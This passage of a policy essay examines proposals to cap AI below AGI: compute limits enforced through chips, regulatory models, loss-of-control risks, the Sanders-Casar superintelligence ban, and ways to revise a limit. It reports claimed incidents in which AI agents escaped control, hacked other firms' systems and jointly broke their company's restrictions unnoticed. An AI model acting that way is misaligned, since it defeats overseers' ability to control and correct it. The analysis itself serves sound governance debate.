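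Someone who puts the danger from AI at one in a thousand would reach the opposite answer, since the ban would give up two centuries of discoveries to avoid a risk no bigger than the ones people already live with. Most of the disagreement about whether a civilization should accept a ceiling on AI is about the size of that risk, which can't be estimated from the historical cases. Those cases do suggest that, if the risk is high, a civilization would lose less under a ceiling that forbids as few kinds of work as possible and leaves people their schools, their trade and the AI tools that are already safe. This would be hard to do in 2026 because the companies' best models can already solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so a limit set safely below AGI might take away some of the tools that scientists now use.

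## Who should set a ceiling, and how could it be revised?

A government that wanted to stop AI short of AGI but let scientists keep their tools would need a limit that inspectors could check. Nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is, but inspectors could count the arithmetic operations that a company's chips perform to train and run it. A limit on that count would be simple to write, but it would go out of date within a year, so the power to revise it would matter more than the power to set the first limit.

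### Aguirre's caps on computing power

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes that governments impose two caps on AI. One would limit the total computation that goes into an AI's output to 10^27 operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), and the other would limit a system's speed to 10^20 operations a second. The cap on the total limits how capable a model can become, and no company had reached it when Aguirre wrote in March 2025. The cap on speed stops people from making up for a weaker model by running it very fast. By Aguirre's rough conversion, it would allow one system about 100,000 of the H100 chips that were then common.

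The total covers more than the final training run. If a company uses a large model to write practice material for a small one, the large model's operations count towards the small one's total. Otherwise a company could build up ability in one model and pass it to another without the transfer counting towards the second model's total.

Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, so Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips. Chips in a large cluster would send records of their work to a remote "governor" and would need its regular permission to keep running. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chips, but designers could require signatures from several governors, so that none could authorise a run alone.

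The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty and create an international agency. The agency would agree the caps with member states, lower them as algorithms improved, and raise them if designers could offer something like a mathematical proof of safety. States that stayed out would have trouble buying the best chips. A country that makes no advanced chips would be joining a bargained ceiling whose terms others had already settled.

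### Why the number has to keep falling

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates of the yearly reduction in computing needed, which range from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts it at about sixfold.

If the gain is r-fold a year, a cap of 10^27 operations must fall to 10^27 / r^t after t years just to hold capability where it was:

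| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| threefold | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| sixfold | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

As the computation needed for a given capability falls, inspectors also have to watch more companies. Aguirre would require registration or reporting from clusters that perform 10^18 operations a second, which in early 2025 meant about $5 million worth of the newest chips. Such a cluster would need about 32 years to perform 10^27 operations, but after two years of sixfold annual gains it could reach the same capability in under eleven months. Chips also get cheaper, so a rule that at first covered a few giant companies would soon have to cover many smaller ones.

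Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and says that at such a rate a cap would not stay useful for very long. Even Barnett's lowest estimate is higher. If the computing needed fell sixfold a year, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow models that would have needed 36 times the permitted computing when governments adopted the cap.

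Governments could slow the drift by restricting research on algorithms. Barnett thinks they would have to if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months, and suggests that officials might keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This monitoring would resemble the reports that German physicists had to file under Law No. 25, and it would turn a narrow limit on machines into a broad limit on research. Governments could instead leave research alone and lower the limit on machines every year, but that would mean trusting somebody to lower it by the right amount.

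### A limit that follows the evidence

A fixed limit on AI capability makes sense only if people set it at the right level. If AI turns out to be safer than they feared, the limit should be loosened. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) works out mathematically how a regulator should decide when to loosen it.

In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. People learn partly by doing, as a company scales the technology up and sees what happens, and partly by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Learning by doing is risky because nobody in the model can scale the technology back down, but waiting means losing any good it would have done in the meantime.

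The company and the public want different things because the company may keep an outsized share of the gains or escape part of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the next step up would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 10 if it is bad, and that the company would get the full gain but bear only 5 of the loss. Society should want the step only if the technology is more likely good than bad. The company will want it whenever the chance of good is above one in three, because at one in three its expected gain (a third of 10) equals its expected loss (two-thirds of 5).

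In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and raises it or leaves it unchanged as evidence arrives. The company may choose any level up to the cap. If it reaches the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short, it has probably seen something worrying, and because it is less concerned about harm than the public is, any evidence that deters it would also have deterred the public. In the paper's example, a company that holds back must think the chance of a good outcome is below one in three.

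The regulator therefore does not need to know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society more in the worst case. But the guarantee is modest, ensuring only that society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had acted on its own evidence. For example, a company that privately put the chance of a good outcome at 40 percent would still go up to the cap, and society would be worse off.

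They also prove that the cap is the only such rule a regulator would never want to abandon halfway. A regulator that promised companies a future reward for caution might break the promise once the companies had been cautious. The cap contains no such promise, so the regulator doesn't need to be bound to it in advance.

The model assumes that the regulator wants exactly what is good for society, can see how far the company has gone, and can stop it exactly at the cap. A regulator of AI sees operations and has to guess at capability. The model also has only one regulator and no foreign rival. A guarantor that profited from keeping the cap low would violate the assumption about the regulator's aims, on which the proof depends, and nothing in the model would correct this. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should decide.

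In the model, the cap can stay fixed but can never be lowered, whereas Aguirre's limit on the number of operations has to be lowered to hold capability constant. The two are compatible if the cap is on capability and the number of operations is only what that capability currently requires.

In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. Three months later US Senator Bernie Sanders was citing new evidence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his Senate office, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In another incident, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the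 internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A regulator following the model could have weighed these incidents only after learning of them, and might then have kept the cap where it was.

### When tightening comes too late

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can always stop the technology at its present level. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that governments may lose the power to do so.

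A ceiling set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. Officials can raise a low cap the next day and will have lost some time, but lowering a high one does nothing about the models that companies have already built. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so inspectors who want to prevent a dangerous model from being built can watch a small number of very large buildings. Once the model exists, they have to find every copy, because running it takes only a few chips. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that all the copies are gone.

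Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose control and classes five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, which cannot be undiscovered, new and far more efficient kinds of AI, and the creation, release or independent spread of dangerous models. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including chips scattered too widely to trace and public dependence on AI. He counts only four as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and a state's refusal to admit inspectors, which the state could later withdraw.

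He also thinks there is no clear point of no return. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict before training what a model will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early with steps that wouldn't stop AI development: tracking chips, keeping the number of chip factories small, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing and opening talks between Washington and Beijing.

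The case for tracking chips is good, since tracking costs little and would help with almost any later policy. But the argument for acting early because nobody can see the threshold would have applied in any year, since the threshold might always be close. A government that keeps the option of restraining AI also gains a lasting say over what everyone else's large computers may do. Aguirre admits that his own scheme looks, within one country, a lot like nationalising computation.

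### Deciding what counts

Computing power is only a proxy for what people fear, so some limits have to address that directly. Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and concedes that not everyone will agree on whether or when it exists. His rules would require developers to get a government's approval before training a system that was strong in all three.

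He defines a system as strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks "without significant human oversight or intervention". A company could pay someone to click a button once an hour and argue that its system was under oversight. An official would then have to decide whether the clicking counted as oversight. The Amish construction firm used a similar gap between a rule's wording and its purpose when it gave its computers to a supplier but left them on the same desks.

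Aguirre would also let people combine several tools into one highly general and highly capable system, provided that no part came close to AGI and people firmly controlled the result. So the interpreter also decides what counts as one system. Without any formal revision, an interpreter could broaden a ban on AGI to cover a hospital's diagnostic system, or narrow it until it covered no product on the market.

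People who enhance themselves are an even harder case. A limit defined by comparison with humans depends on which humans the interpreter picks, and it moves if people change. If drugs made one generation much cleverer, a machine that would have broken the ban in their grandparents' day might become legal. With implants, the person herself could exceed the limit, a problem that could also arise under Goertzel's AI Nanny. Aguirre counts digital operations, which would include the computing behind an implant but not the work of the brain around it. Inspectors can switch off a data centre and argue about it afterwards, but switching off an implant could take away part of a person, so she ought to have a hearing first, before somebody other than the enforcer.

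### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Much can depend on such definitions, as an American bill from September 2026 shows. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

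The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, before the bill itself. They define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Cappelletti, reporting on the finished bill, writes only "exceeds". The difference matters because AI that only matches people is AGI.

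The bill would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines this as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

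Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". In November the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. People could argue about whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also bans automating research, without that qualifier. Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

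The objection is strong if the sponsors mean to leave current models alone. Someone who shares Barnett's worries might reply that banning the precursors is the point, since a model that can do AI research could lead to something worse before anyone had agreed that it was superintelligent. But then the sponsors should say that they are banning some of today's leading systems, because the public would expect a "ban on superintelligence" to be much narrower.

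It is also unclear who could change the list. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would monitor AI for dangerous capabilities and enforce the ban, with a board of experts to advise it. The summary does not mention anyone with the power to add or remove a trait. If the list is fixed in the statute, Congress would need to pass another law to change it. The department would still have wide discretion, because it would have to judge which systems displayed a trait.

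The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects mainly to the ban's duration. He wants an AI agency and could accept a pause lasting years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Any later Congress could repeal the ban, so for Americans "permanent" would mean only that it had no end date. But the bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through treaties where possible and tools such as export controls. Voters in some other countries could therefore face a limit that they had not chosen and could not lift.

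### Four ways to revise a limit

The drafters of a ceiling can let it expire on a set date, schedule regular reviews, give the people it binds a vote, or leave changes to the guarantor. These rules differ most in what happens when nobody acts and in how well they keep a numerical limit up to date.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Keeping up with sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | the limit ends | no change until the date |
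| Scheduled review | the limit stays | only at each review |
| Vote of the capped people | the limit stays | slow, unless voters delegate |
| Guarantor's discretion | the limit stays | immediate, if the guarantor chooses |

An expiry date can fail because renewal becomes a habit. Britain's Parliament passed "temporary" terrorism powers in 1974, kept renewing or re-enacting them, and replaced them with a permanent law in 2000. It can also fail when a divided legislature does nothing, as when the American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004. With AGI, such a lapse could be fatal, so an expiry date makes most sense for limits that would do more harm by lasting too long than by ending too soon. An expiry date is also set without knowing whether the danger will have passed by then, as with the 200-year limit on Goertzel's AI Nanny.

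Some drafters replace the date with a condition. In March, Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) that would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The pause in the September bill would end once the new department had written its rules, so it could last indefinitely if the department never finished them.

Regular review suits a limit when people expect to learn more about the risks behind it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health barred the scientists it funded from some gene-splicing experiments and required strict containment for others. The permitted experiments turned out to be safe, and by the early 1980s the agency's advisers had relaxed most of the rules. This process is close to the one Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, and it worked partly because scientists could gather evidence from less risky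 experiments without risking a disaster.

Reviews fail if they come too rarely or if the reviewers can't agree. Amish districts reconsider their rules every six months. Sixfold yearly gains would loosen a fixed computing cap by a factor of about 2.4 in that time, and by a factor of 7,776 over the five years between NPT review conferences. A review held on time can still fail if one member can block changes, as under the NPT's amendment rule.

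A vote gives the people under the limit the final say, as Pettit's account of freedom requires. But a referendum on how many operations a company may perform would be absurd, and it would have to be repeated within months. Voters could instead choose the aim, for example that no machine should be able to do AI research unaided, and let technicians set the number, but the technicians would then be interpreting the aim.

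Votes on AI carry a further risk, because one side can use AI to campaign. Barnett cites evidence that AI can persuade people effectively, and one case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. Aguirre's appeal to "humanity as a whole" seems to call for a worldwide vote, but there is no agreed form for one. If every state had one vote, Tuvalu would count for as much as India, and if every person did, India and China alone would cast more than a third of the votes.

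A guarantor with discretion can act within hours and may understand the danger best. But the arrangement fails when the guarantor's interests differ from those of the people under the limit, as when the Allies raised Germany's steel quota because they needed the steel. If the guarantor's own position depends on the ceiling, as in Birch, it may never declare the danger over.

For a limit that humans enforce, dividing the work seems better than picking one rule. Voters or their representatives could set the aim, and an agency could lower the limit quickly as algorithms improved. Each cut would lapse after some months unless legislators confirmed it. Raising the limit could require approval from both the agency and the legislature, since a mistaken increase is harder to undo than a mistaken cut. Aguirre's chips could help enforce this division, because several governors would have to sign before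 a large run could start. The limit would be slow to loosen, and some people would miss cures that a bolder agency would have allowed. The arrangement also wouldn't help people under a superintelligence, which could ignore both the signatures and the votes.

### Judging a ceiling from underneath

All of these rules except the guarantor's discretion need someone under the ceiling who can tell whether it is still right, but a ceiling makes such people scarce. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, a cap that never moves ends learning by doing and leaves only waiting, and waiting may not reveal the dangers of a machine that nobody has built. A ban that lasts until scientists agree that AGI is safe could last forever, because it stops much of the work that might persuade them.

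Barnett's version of a ban reduces the problem because people could still run existing models and, with approval, do small or narrow training runs. Universities could therefore keep teaching the subject and testing ideas about safety, but critics would still have to guess how far results from weak systems apply to strong ones.

Ordinary regulators already depend on the companies they regulate. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a company always knows at least as much about its technology as the regulator does. OpenAI took two weeks to notice its agents, which suggests that even the company may learn late. Barnett wants mandatory reports, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps resident inspectors like those at American nuclear power stations. These measures would give the public more than one source of information.

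People living under a superintelligent guarantor might have no other source of information about whether a ceiling was still needed. If they asked why a line of research was dangerous, a full answer might teach them how to cause the harm, so the guarantor could have an honest reason to withhold it. A dishonest guarantor could give the same reason. The people could ask for forecasts they were able to check, as a farmer can judge a weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology. The results would show whether the guarantor understood the world, but it could forecast harvests and epidemics truthfully for a century and still lie about whether AGI had become safe to build.
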